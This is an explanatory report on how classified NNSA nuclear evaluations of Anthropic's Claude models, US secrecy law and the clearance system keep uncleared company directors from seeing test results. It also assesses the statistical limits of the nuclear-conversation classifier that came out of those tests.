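# Classified AI capability evaluations and corporate overseers without security clearances

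## Classification, clearances and the people who oversee AI companies

Classified AI capability evaluations are tests in which US government agencies measure how much an advanced AI model could help someone carry out a nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber attack. Part of the material is secret by law. The agencies include the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile and counter-proliferation, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The companies that build these models have directors, trustees or outside advisers who oversee management. An overseer may not have a security clearance, which is the government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Overseers without one may be unable to see the most serious findings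 about a model, even though their job is to judge how the company handles those findings.

Suppose a company has finished a new model and its board meets to approve the release. The directors have test reports on most risks, but on nuclear weapons they have only one line from management, saying that a government team has tested the model and the company sees no obstacle. The result is classified, and none of the directors holds a clearance, though two did in earlier careers. They have to approve, refuse or postpone the release without reading the result, and an employee who described it to them would risk prosecution.

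The meeting is invented, but tests of this kind exist. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, which means it tested the model by trying to draw dangerous output from it. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

### Two kinds of classified information

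Most American secrets are classified under an executive order, currently Executive Order 13526 of 2009. An official with the right authority decides that a piece of information needs protection and marks it. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, which is why the Department of Energy's *Overview of Access Authorization Process for Applicants* (2022) describes classified information as, generally, "official" information. Of the three levels, Confidential applies to information whose disclosure would damage national security, Secret to information whose disclosure would do serious damage, and Top Secret to information whose disclosure would do exceptionally grave damage.

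A federal statute protects nuclear secrets. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress moved atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission and kept the Manhattan Project's strict controls on information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The Act called the protected information Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, the 1954 Act that replaced it defines the term as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (in essence plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies or formally removes it.

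This definition applies regardless of who produced the information or whether an official has marked it as classified. Data that fit the definition are therefore classified from the moment they exist, which lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine. Under the implementing rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the Director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides otherwise. The Director weighs, among other things, how widely known the information is, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist towards a weapon, and what the public would gain from it. The Director cannot classify the information if significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy.

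The definition is broad, but the rules narrow it considerably in practice. They presume that basic physics and chemistry, civilian power reactors, the generic effects of nuclear weapons and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material are unclassified. They presume that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing the material are secret. Often the outline of a subject is unclassified but its details are secret, so a single conversation with a model about nuclear technology could start with clearly unclassified information and end with secret information.

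Restricted Data also stay secret for longer because, unlike information classified by executive order, they cannot become public automatically on a set date. A leak does not declassify them either. The Energy and Defense Departments can jointly move weapons information into a category called Formerly Restricted Data if they decide that it mainly concerns the military use of weapons. Despite the name, this information remains classified, and section 142 of the Act (available on govinfo) lets the departments move it back in some cases.

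None of this applies to biological, chemical or cyber risks, where the government can classify information only under the executive order. If a company tests its own model on biology with its own questions and staff, the result will usually be unclassified and belong to the company. If a government agency runs the test with its own questions, the findings are government information, which the agency can classify.

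The nuclear rules are under review. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set expiry dates for a long list of regulations. Those on nuclear classification and access to Restricted Data were to expire after five years unless the Secretary extended them. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after adverse comments, but Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) points out that a companion proposal with the same aim could still lead to a similar rule. Even if the regulations expired, the Act's definition of Restricted Data would remain in place.

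### Text written by a private company's model

It is only partly settled how far these rules reach when the "author" is a commercial language model. The regulations apply to any person who generates information with the potential to be Restricted Data, with no exception for private companies. The Energy Department may classify information that a private party produced without a government contract, but only through a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, who cannot delegate the task. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, though it need not disclose any details.

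The status of a text before the Secretary has made a decision remains open. On the broad reading, a model's answer that contains a workable weapon design is Restricted Data as soon as it appears on the screen, and the general presumption for new information supports this. On the narrower reading, privately generated information becomes secret only with the written decision, since the special procedure would otherwise have little purpose. The two provisions are hard to reconcile, and the regulations do not specify how to do so.

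Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model which gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well communicate Restricted Data, even if it pieced the instructions together from public sources. They add that the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers it learned in training, which anyone can download) might themselves be born secret, in whole or in part, if someone can retrieve nuclear secrets from them and no filter can reliably prevent it. For a closed model, whose output the company can filter, perhaps only the output would be born secret.

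Zhang and Henderson's main authority is *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 case. Howard Morland, a writer, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees for an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government conceded that the underlying science was in the public domain but argued that the danger lay in bringing together concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction against publication. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared in print elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on the doctrine. Zhang and Henderson note that the decision is not binding. It gives reasonable support to the idea that a synthesis of public facts can be secret, the point that matters most for language models, but little support for anything more.

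The Act also makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that developers who have publicly warned about the nuclear risks of their models would struggle to deny that they had such reason. This seems too quick, because a general warning that future models may become dangerous falls short of knowing that a particular answer to a particular user discloses a secret.

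The uncertainty has practical effects even if no prosecutor acts on it. Anyone who generates material that may contain Restricted Data and intends to publish it must first have the Energy Department review it. A developer could not safely include a detailed nuclear answer in its system card, the report on capabilities, tests and safeguards that it publishes with a model, even if its own model wrote the answer. Its staff also could not assume that they may share the answer with the board.

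### How a person gets access

The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) sets out the fixed order of steps for gaining access to classified information. The process begins when a federal agency, acting as sponsor, concludes that a person's duties require that access. Nobody can start the process on their own, regardless of their seniority or willingness to pay.

The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire, and investigators, in most cases from the Defense Department, check the answers and the person's background. Federal employees decide the outcome under thirteen guidelines. Several of these could matter to members of technology boards, notably those on foreign influence, financial considerations and outside activities. With limited exceptions, only US citizens qualify, which rules out some directors. In the 2019 fiscal year, the fastest 90 per cent of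 cases in the intelligence agencies took an average of 125 days for a Secret clearance and 172 days for Top Secret, so a company that first considers clearances a few weeks before a release is too late.

Clearance levels match classification levels, but the Energy Department uses its own terms. It grants an "access authorization", which differs from an ordinary clearance chiefly in that it can give access to Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the L authorization corresponds roughly to a Confidential or Secret clearance and the Q authorization to Top Secret. But the department regards nuclear data as more sensitive than other information at the same level and requires a Q for Secret Restricted Data. A director with a Secret clearance might therefore be eligible to read a Secret report on a model's cyber abilities but not one on its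 knowledge of weapon design. Access to information about intelligence sources and to certain special programmes carries further conditions, sometimes including a polygraph test.

Before seeing any classified information, a newly cleared person signs a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also have a need to know, which means needing the particular information for an authorised task. A clearance establishes only that someone is eligible for access. The Department of Energy (2022) says that being authorised does not entitle a person to see all classified information. Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process* rules out access "solely by virtue of the individual's office, position, or security clearance". A board seat is an office in this sense. It gives a director a right to information under company law, but the government does not have to treat that right as a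 need to know.

Agencies can grant temporary access to classified information while a background investigation is still running, and an agency head can grant emergency access to an otherwise ineligible person to meet an imminent threat or defend the homeland. The government decides whether to use either exception, so a board facing a difficult vote cannot invoke one itself.

### What a company can and cannot do for its directors

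Companies cannot grant security clearances themselves. A company working under a government contract first determines that an employee needs access for the job, then tells the agency that commissioned the work, which considers whether to begin the clearance process. This process is based on the assumption that the person will do something for the government. A director who wants a test result in order to judge whether a commercial product should be released does not fit that assumption well. An agency could decide that informed board oversight serves its own purposes and sponsor the director on that ground, but the general rules do not require it to.

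An Access Permit is another route to Restricted Data, and it lets a private holder receive specified categories of nuclear information. Under the regulation in FindLaw's *Access to Restricted Data* (2025), the permit holder determines whether an individual's duties require access. This gives a company more say over need to know than it would have under an ordinary contract. The government still grants the permit and each individual's access authorization.

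The company as an organisation also needs approval. A facility clearance is a determination that an entity "is eligible for access to classified information of a certain level", according to the regulatory definition quoted in *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?*, a guide on a jobs site for cleared workers. It applies to the whole legal entity as well as its buildings. The company cannot apply for itself either. Under the industrial security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a government contracting body or a company that already holds a facility clearance must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for a contract or agreement that is in place or in preparation.

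A facility clearance lets a company lawfully receive classified material, but it does not make the people inside the company eligible for access. A director of a cleared company may remain uncleared, in some cases under an exclusion resolution, a formal board decision that a named director will not have access to the company's classified information. An employee's personal clearance cannot replace the company's. *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?* explains that neither the company nor its employees may have access to classified information until the government has approved the company itself.

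Companies sometimes appoint retired officials or officers to their boards, but these directors' old clearances may no longer be active, so they may have no more access to classified material than their colleagues. An agency grants a clearance because a position requires access, and that reason ends when the person leaves the position. Background investigations also go out of date. The Energy Department's rule for Top Secret and Q holders has been a new investigation every five years, although the government is now replacing periodic checks with continuous automated ones. The main advantage former officials have is that they can regain a clearance more quickly, because agencies must generally accept each other's clearances and a recent investigation may spare them a new one. They still need a sponsor, however. Even a former official who keeps an active clearance through another role, such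 as a seat on a government advisory panel, has a need to know only for that role.

### Directors, committees, trustees and advisers

The word "overseer" covers people with very different powers, and the rules on access affect them differently.

The board of directors has legal authority over the company. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, can require reports from management, and may have to vote on major releases. Its members usually have the best argument for a need to know, since a decision depends on them. Most also serve part-time and have other employers and investments that a clearance investigator would have to examine.

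Many boards pass detailed work to a committee, and an AI company may have one for safety. Its members read more than the other directors, question the technical staff, and in some companies can delay a release. A committee is also practical for classified matters because an agency might agree to clear two or three people when it would not consider clearing a whole board. The other directors would then rely on colleagues who are not free to explain their reasons.

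Trustees are outside the company but have some power over it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, can elect directors. Trustees are not employees and are usually not parties to the company's agreements with the government, so it is harder to see which agency would sponsor them for a clearance, or for what task.

Members of an advisory council have the weakest position. They offer expertise but have no vote, and they see what management chooses to show them. Some may hold clearances from their main jobs in universities or national laboratories, but advising a company privately would not normally give them a need to know.

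### Questions, answers, score and verdict

Classification applies to information, and an evaluation involves at least four pieces of it: the questions, the model's answers, the score, and the conclusion someone draws from the score. Each can be secret or public independently of the others, so calling the whole test "classified" is often too imprecise. This division has no legal standing, but which pieces the company has received matters a good deal to a director.

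The questions in an evaluation are often its most sensitive part. A good question about a weapon reveals which step the writer considers difficult. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House told agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Harmless questions can also become sensitive when combined. Under the nuclear rules, a large number of unclassified items may become classified as a collection because of their selection, arrangement or completeness. Officials never mark such a compilation paragraph by paragraph, so it has no open portions that a company could show its board.

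The model's answers are a stranger case, since they come from a commercial product that has no clearance. Some will repeat textbooks, some will be wrong, and a few may be both correct and secret. Knowing which are which is itself sensitive. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of suspected nuclear secrets in the open literature, because a comment can do more damage than the original text. The same reasoning would apply to grading a model's answers. A company's engineers could conceivably have a full transcript of a test and still not know which of the model's answers, if any, were correct.

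An outsider would learn nothing about bombs from the fact that a model answered 14 of 50 questions correctly. The score may still be classified if, combined with other facts, it would show how much of a secret subject the model has covered, because the rules allow two facts that are harmless separately to be classified in combination. Officials may not classify nuclear information to prevent embarrassment to a person or organisation, or to restrain competition, so they may not classify a score merely because it is bad. A director without a clearance who suspects that they have done so can, like any member of the public, write to the Energy Department to propose declassification. The regulation sets no deadline for a reply to such a proposal. Formal challenges do carry deadlines, but only people who already have access to the information can bring them.

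The verdict is the part of a classified evaluation most likely to reach a company's board. It might state that the model offers no significant uplift, meaning no real improvement on what a person could do without it, using other tools. The rules favour this kind of separation. When it is important to give the public as much information as possible, a document's author should put the Restricted Data in a classified addendum and leave the rest open. But an unclassified verdict already contains a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, because someone had to choose the score at which concern begins. A director who receives only the verdict cannot tell whether the model scored far below that threshold or just under it, and may not know whether the agency or the company chose the threshold.

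## The nuclear tests of Claude by the National Nuclear Security Administration

Anthropic supplied its model Claude, and government staff tested it on the subject of nuclear weapons in a Top Secret computing environment. Anthropic says the NNSA gave it only high-level metrics and guidance in return. The company runs no such tests itself, so its management has no detailed results to pass on to directors. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and it is unclear whether the tests have continued.

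### Who ran the tests, and where

Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership* explains that nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that a private company struggles to evaluate the risk alone. Grading is probably much of the difficulty. Whoever judges a model's answer about a weapon design has to know the correct design, and the people who know it are not allowed to confirm it to outsiders. A company could write questions from textbooks and have physicists mark the answers, but it would mainly learn how well the model knows the textbooks.

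The NNSA employs people who can do the grading. Its own staff carried out the red-teaming in what Anthropic calls a secure environment. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official then responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios in 2024 that there was "a national security imperative" to test whether AI could generate output that poses nuclear or radiological risks. (Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.)

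Axios reports that Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. Amazon therefore probably hosted the Top Secret environment, although Axios does not name the operator.

Where a test is run affects who can see it. On a government system approved for Top Secret material, testers can put classified facts into their questions, and the model's answers stay under government control. On Anthropic's ordinary service, both the questions and the answers would pass through commercial computers. It is reasonable to infer that the company's engineers never saw most of the test questions and answers, but Anthropic does not say so explicitly.

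It is also unclear which version of Claude the NNSA tested. Axios describes the aim as finding out whether people could abuse the model to develop weapons, and making sure that it did not share dangerous information. That could mean testing whether the released model refuses dangerous requests, or testing what it can reveal without safeguards. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second. In the biology tests described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also uses "helpful-only" versions, with the safeguards removed, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. The card's nuclear passage does not specify the version. If the NNSA tested only the released model, a reassuring result would be weak evidence about what a user could learn by getting around its refusals. Which version Anthropic handed over is a fact about the company's own conduct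 and probably unclassified, so a director could ask management about it.

### The start date and the 2024 memorandum

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of the work. The Opus 4.6 card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 date the company's formal partnership with the NNSA from February 2024. On its August 2025 web page about the partnership, Anthropic writes that it partnered with the agency "last April", which must mean April 2024 because a year of red-teaming followed before the announcement. Axios also dates the red-teaming of Claude 3 Sonnet from April 2024.

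The simplest explanation, which is likely but unconfirmed, is that the two sides made a formal agreement in February and began testing in April. This fits the Axios account well but fits the web page less well, because the page gives April as the start of the partnership itself. Both system cards link to that page without mentioning the difference.

The first phase was a pilot due to run through February 2025, during which the NNSA moved on to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The work continued afterward. When Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier for nuclear conversations in August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described a partnership of more than a year, and Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the agency on evaluations.

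Axios says the partnership was meant to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, whereas Anthropic describes an assessment of proliferation risk. The two aims are compatible, but a department that wants to deploy a model is a customer as well as a tester. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), by early 2026 Claude was available at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and employs nearly 10,000 people. There is no sign that this influenced the tests, but a director who hears that the Energy Department is content with Claude should ask whether that view comes from the people who tested the model or from those who use it.

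In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. According to Axios, it asked several agencies, including the Energy Department, to test the safety of AI models in classified settings. This gave presidential backing to the tests the NNSA had begun with Anthropic some months earlier. Such a memorandum instructs agencies but does not by itself oblige a developer to hand over a model, and Anthropic describes its cooperation with the NNSA as voluntary.

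It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in force. Axios wrote after the 2024 election that the testing partnerships might not survive the change of administration, but the NNSA's work with Anthropic continued until at least early 2026. This does not show that the memorandum is still in force, because the tests began without it and could have continued without it. If it has lapsed, the tests depend on both sides' willingness to continue them.

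### What came back to Anthropic

When the pilot became public in November 2024, Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the testing was sensitive. It told Axios that it planned to share findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The later system cards suggest that Anthropic had little detail to share.

The Opus 4.6 card covers radiological and nuclear risk in only five sentences. Anthropic says that it runs no internal evaluations for these risks and has a formal partnership with the NNSA to evaluate its models. It does not publish the results, but says they inform safety measures it develops with the NNSA. To protect sensitive nuclear information, according to the card, the NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with the company. Anthropic presents the partnership as proof of its commitment to rigorous third-party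 testing.

Anthropic withholds the results from the public, and the NNSA withholds the details from Anthropic. A director can normally ask to see what the company keeps confidential, but a board's usual powers cover only information the company has. The directors can question the chief executive, demand documents, order an internal audit or replace the management, and still learn nothing beyond the metrics and the guidance.

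A few employees with security clearances may have learned more in a secure briefing, although the word "only" in the system card counts against this. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in its later dispute with the government, states that the Defense Department approved a facility clearance for the company and numerous personal clearances for its staff. A cleared employee could not lawfully pass any such information on to an uncleared director.

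Anthropic does not explain what the metrics are, so it is hard to judge how much a board could learn from them. A high-level metric could be the share of dangerous questions that the model answered correctly, a rating on a scale, or a comparison with the previous model. Anthropic also does not state whether the metrics are classified. If they are not, no secrecy law prevents the directors from seeing what management sees, and the only obstacle would be the company's habits or its agreement with the NNSA.

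After the year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help to tell worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company's team, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier. However, Anthropic could not learn from the list how well Claude itself could answer questions about nuclear weapons.

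### How the nuclear passage compares with the rest of the cards

Anthropic gives a fuller account of its biological tests. The Opus 4.6 card names each test, describes the method, and usually gives a threshold and a score. For two long virology tasks, a score below 50 per cent rules out the capability that worries the company, and a score above 80 per cent is evidence of it. Opus 4.6 scored 79 per cent on the influenza task, just below the upper threshold. In a separate trial, people who used the model to plan creative biology work performed about twice as well as people without it, although experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. A director with no scientific training can see from these figures that the model is close to a threshold, and can ask what the company will do when the next model crosses it.

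In the nuclear passage, Anthropic does not name a test or give a threshold, score or test date. It also does not state that the NNSA tested Opus 4.6. It writes that the partnership evaluates "our AI models", which could mean every major release or only some.

Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied to both cards, Anthropic assigned each model a safety level, which determined the safeguards it needed. One threshold, CBRN-4, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the company made a single decision about all of them. A model would cross the threshold if it could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The company's specialist teams wrote a report on each model's capabilities, another internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.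 They concluded that neither model crossed the threshold.

The two decision-makers could weigh the company's own trials for biology, but Anthropic states that it relies on partners for the nuclear weapons assessment, so there they had to trust a summary. They may have been right to do so, since the NNSA knows far more about nuclear weapons than they do. But Anthropic is responsible for deciding that a model stays below the threshold, and it could not check the nuclear evidence for that decision.

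The nuclear passages in the two cards are identical except for "U.S." in the first and "US" in the second, but the text around them changed. In the Opus 4.5 card of November 2025, Anthropic judged that current models were "significantly far away" from CBRN-4. In the Opus 4.6 card of February 2026, it judged only that they were "short of" the threshold, and added that the margin for future models was narrowing. The reasons it gives come from biology, where its automated tests had become too easy to rule much out. A reader cannot tell whether the NNSA's results supported this change, contradicted it or played no part in it. The unchanged nuclear passage is no evidence that the nuclear risk stayed the same, because Anthropic could have printed it whatever the NNSA had found.

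Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 4.5 card that it has a limited understanding of who might build biological weapons and which capabilities they would need, partly because of "information access restrictions". It makes no similar admission about nuclear weapons, but its understanding there is probably no better, since it runs no nuclear tests itself and the secrecy rules are stricter.

### Khlaaf's objection

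Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that there is much to protect against. According to the institute's summary of her view, Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon is both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier that stops Claude from revealing nuclear secrets is pointless if Claude never had access to them. Khlaaf was criticizing the classifier, but her argument also applies to the tests, because the failure of government experts to get secrets out of Claude proves little if it has none to reveal.

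Anthropic's disclosures about its training data partly support her. For Opus 4.6, the company lists public information from the internet up to May 2025, non-public data from third parties, data from contractors and consenting users, and data it generated itself. Nothing on the list suggests that anyone deliberately trained the model on classified documents.

That is weaker than showing that the model has no access to nuclear secrets. A leak does not declassify Restricted Data, so the public internet may contain material that is still legally secret, and a model trained on the internet may have absorbed some of it. Secrets can also arise from combining public facts, as the government argued in the *Progressive* case. Language models are good at combining scattered information, and they are getting better. A weapons programme also involves many problems whose solutions are not secret, such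 as machining, procurement and project planning, and a model could help with those without knowing anything classified.

Anthropic says it tests because it needs to watch closely whether increasingly capable models can give users dangerous technical knowledge. The NNSA's reason, in Smith's words to Axios, is the national security imperative. Both statements predate Khlaaf's criticism. They give reasons to look for a danger, but no evidence that it exists. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published a result that would answer Khlaaf's doubt on that point.

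The classified results could probably settle much of the disagreement. Khlaaf was right about the models of that period if Claude gave the NNSA's testers nothing beyond textbook knowledge, and wrong if it gave them correct details that are not in the open literature. The people who know the results cannot disclose them, and even confirming that she was wrong would reveal that a commercial model contained nuclear secrets. The NNSA kept testing for more than a year and then helped to build a classifier, which is weak evidence that it found something worth guarding against. It might have done the same as a precaution, or because it expected later models to be more dangerous.

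Even if she is wrong about the training data, her phrase "security theater" describes a real problem. The partnership improves Anthropic's reputation somewhat, though nobody outside the government can examine the results. When Anthropic cites it as proof of rigorous testing, readers can confirm that the NNSA is a serious institution, but they have to take the rigour of the tests on trust. A director without a security clearance has to rely on trust in much the same way.

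### The order of 27 February 2026

The partnership then ran into a dispute unrelated to nuclear testing. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to most of this but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. On 27 February 2026, Trump announced on social media that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic’s technology". *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that most agencies had to stop at once, while the Pentagon had six months to phase the technology out.

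Trump's instruction, as Anthropic quotes it in its complaint, has no exception for safety tests. Read literally, it covers them, since NNSA staff cannot question Claude without using it. One could argue that examining a product for dangers is not using it in the sense the president meant, and that the government needs to scrutinise a company more when that company is out of favour. It is unclear whether anyone in the Energy Department made that argument.

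A second order on the same day could have affected the tests indirectly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company. This could have included Amazon, which works with the military and whose cloud business had prepared Claude for government use. The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. By the company's account, it excluded Anthropic from Pentagon purchases for certain national security systems but did not withdraw Hegseth's broader announcement. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the effect was to prevent the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations.

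The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, ended its agreement with Anthropic on the day of the order. The State, Treasury and Health departments stopped using the company's products the following Monday, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026). The Energy Department was more guarded. On 6 March, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that an NNSA spokesperson had told the *Exchange Monitor*, a trade publication, that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The statement covers the nuclear tests without mentioning them, and it leaves open whether the NNSA had already stopped.

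Anthropic sued on 9 March in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The Energy Department and its secretary, Chris Wright, are among the many defendants, but when Anthropic described in its complaint how agencies had responded by then, it mentioned no step by that department. Anthropic argued that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions, denied it due process, and acted without authority from Congress. It also cited the 2024 evaluation in the Top Secret environment as evidence that the government had trusted it, and said its staff still had their security clearances. These are a litigant's claims, but the government could easily have checked the one about clearances.

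A court victory could lift the ban and free the NNSA to work with Anthropic on nuclear tests again, but it would not require the agency to do so. Anthropic concedes in its complaint that the government has no duty to use its products, and a voluntary testing partnership is even harder to enforce than a purchase.

In June 2026, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House had led an improvement in relations with Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute, before a new quarrel in which Anthropic's latest models went offline. Better relations would make it easier to resume the tests, but they aren't evidence that the tests resumed. It remains unclear how the Energy Department's review ended, whether any court ruling changed the NNSA's position, and whether its staff have tested any Claude model since the order.

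As of February 2026, Anthropic had no nuclear evaluations of its own, so if the NNSA had stopped testing and nothing had replaced its work, new Claude models would have had no nuclear evaluation. Whether a test took place is a simpler question than what it found, and Anthropic has publicly discussed the existence of the tests since 2024. A director without a clearance could therefore ask management, before each release, whether and when the NNSA tested that model.

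## The nuclear classifier built from classified findings

The nuclear classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA announced on 21 August 2025 came out of secret tests of Claude, but people without security clearances can run and measure it. It sorts conversations on nuclear subjects into concerning and benign, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic published test figures for it, including an accuracy of 96 per cent. That figure measures how well the classifier sorts conversations, so a director cannot use it to judge what Claude knows.

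### From secret tests to a shared list

The NNSA used its red-teaming to develop a list of indicators that distinguish interest in developing nuclear weapons from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says only that the list's classification level allowed the agency to share it, so the list may be unclassified or classified at a level for which some Anthropic employees hold clearances. Anthropic also offered to make its resources available to other AI companies, which suggests that at least the classifier is unclassified. A director has a practical reason to ask whether the list is classified, since the board could read it if it isn't.

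Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. They needed example conversations to test it, but the NNSA had to keep some of its information secret and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. The company therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

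With this method, the NNSA's experts only had to judge whether a question was worrying, which reveals much less than confirming a technical answer about a weapon. But a few hundred labels still show roughly how the agency separates worrying questions from harmless ones, and a very precise indicator would reveal which detail of a weapon matters. The NNSA therefore had a reason to keep its list of indicators general and to leave out any that would reveal a secret. Nobody outside the government can tell whether it left any out.

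### What the test figures support

Anthropic reports that in preliminary testing the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the benign prompts, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Axios first described the 5.2 per cent of concerning prompts that the classifier missed as benign conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected its story. The difference matters because a missed conversation could come from someone working towards a weapon, while a false alarm more likely concerns a student or an engineer.

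Anthropic does not give the number of benign prompts, but the three figures are enough to estimate it. Every error was a missed concerning prompt, so the overall error rate of 3.8 per cent equals the 5.2 per cent miss rate for concerning prompts multiplied by their share of the test. That share is therefore 3.8 divided by 5.2, or about 73 per cent, which leaves about 27 per cent benign. If the total was a little over 300, the results fit about 230 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed 12, and about 85 benign ones.

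Eighty-five benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of benign prompts would still have a 43 per cent chance of making no errors on 85 of them. At a rate of 3.5 per cent, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, the conventional statistical cutoff for ruling a value out. The test is therefore compatible with any false-positive rate from zero to about 3.5 per cent. Even if half the prompts, about 150, had been benign, the upper limit would be about 2 per cent. Anthropic writes that the result suggests the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but the test is too small to support that claim. The detection rate was measured on more prompts, and its plausible range is about 91 to 97 per cent.

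These ranges also depend on Anthropic having measured the classifier on prompts it had not used to improve it. Axios reports that the company used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If it used the same prompts for both, the published figures are probably too favourable. Anthropic does not say whether it kept a separate set for the final measurement.

### Why most flags could be false

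Conversations that raise concerns about nuclear weapons are presumably very rare, which limits what any filter can achieve. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is concerning and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, far below the 3.5 per cent that the test allows. Among 10 million conversations, 100 would be concerning, and the classifier would flag about 95 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct.

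The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, as the same calculation with other rates makes clear:

| Assumed false-positive rate | False flags per 10 million conversations | Real flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 350,000 | 95 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

Anthropic would need to test the classifier on about 300,000 benign prompts without a single error to show that its true rate of false positives is as low as 0.001 per cent.

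The calculation is more favourable if the limit of 3.5 per cent applies only to nuclear conversations. The benign test prompts were probably about nuclear subjects, and the classifier may almost never flag the things most people use Claude for, such as programming or writing letters. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is about something nuclear. Ten million conversations would then include 9,900 benign nuclear ones, and a rate of 3.5 per cent would produce about 350 false flags alongside the 95 real ones. Roughly one flag in five would be real, and a team of reviewers could easily handle the total. Anthropic can find out which calculation is closer to the truth by counting its own flags, and a board can ask for the count without any clearance.

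Overall accuracy is the least useful of the three published figures because it depends on the mix of prompts in the test. Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning. If only one in 100,000 real conversations were concerning, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.999 per cent accurate.

### The classifier on real conversations

Anthropic put the classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) said the classifier could "block" concerning conversations, such as those about building nuclear reactors. Anthropic, however, describes monitoring traffic and flagging conversations, and it classes discussions of nuclear energy as benign. A false alarm does much less harm if the filter only flags conversations, because a reviewer loses some time but the user can carry on.

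The classifier produced no false alarms in the test, but some soon appeared in real conversations. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these errors with hierarchical summarization, an additional step that reviews several flagged conversations together and so has more context than the classifier. The company acknowledges that its synthetic prompts were clear examples and that real conversations are often harder to classify.

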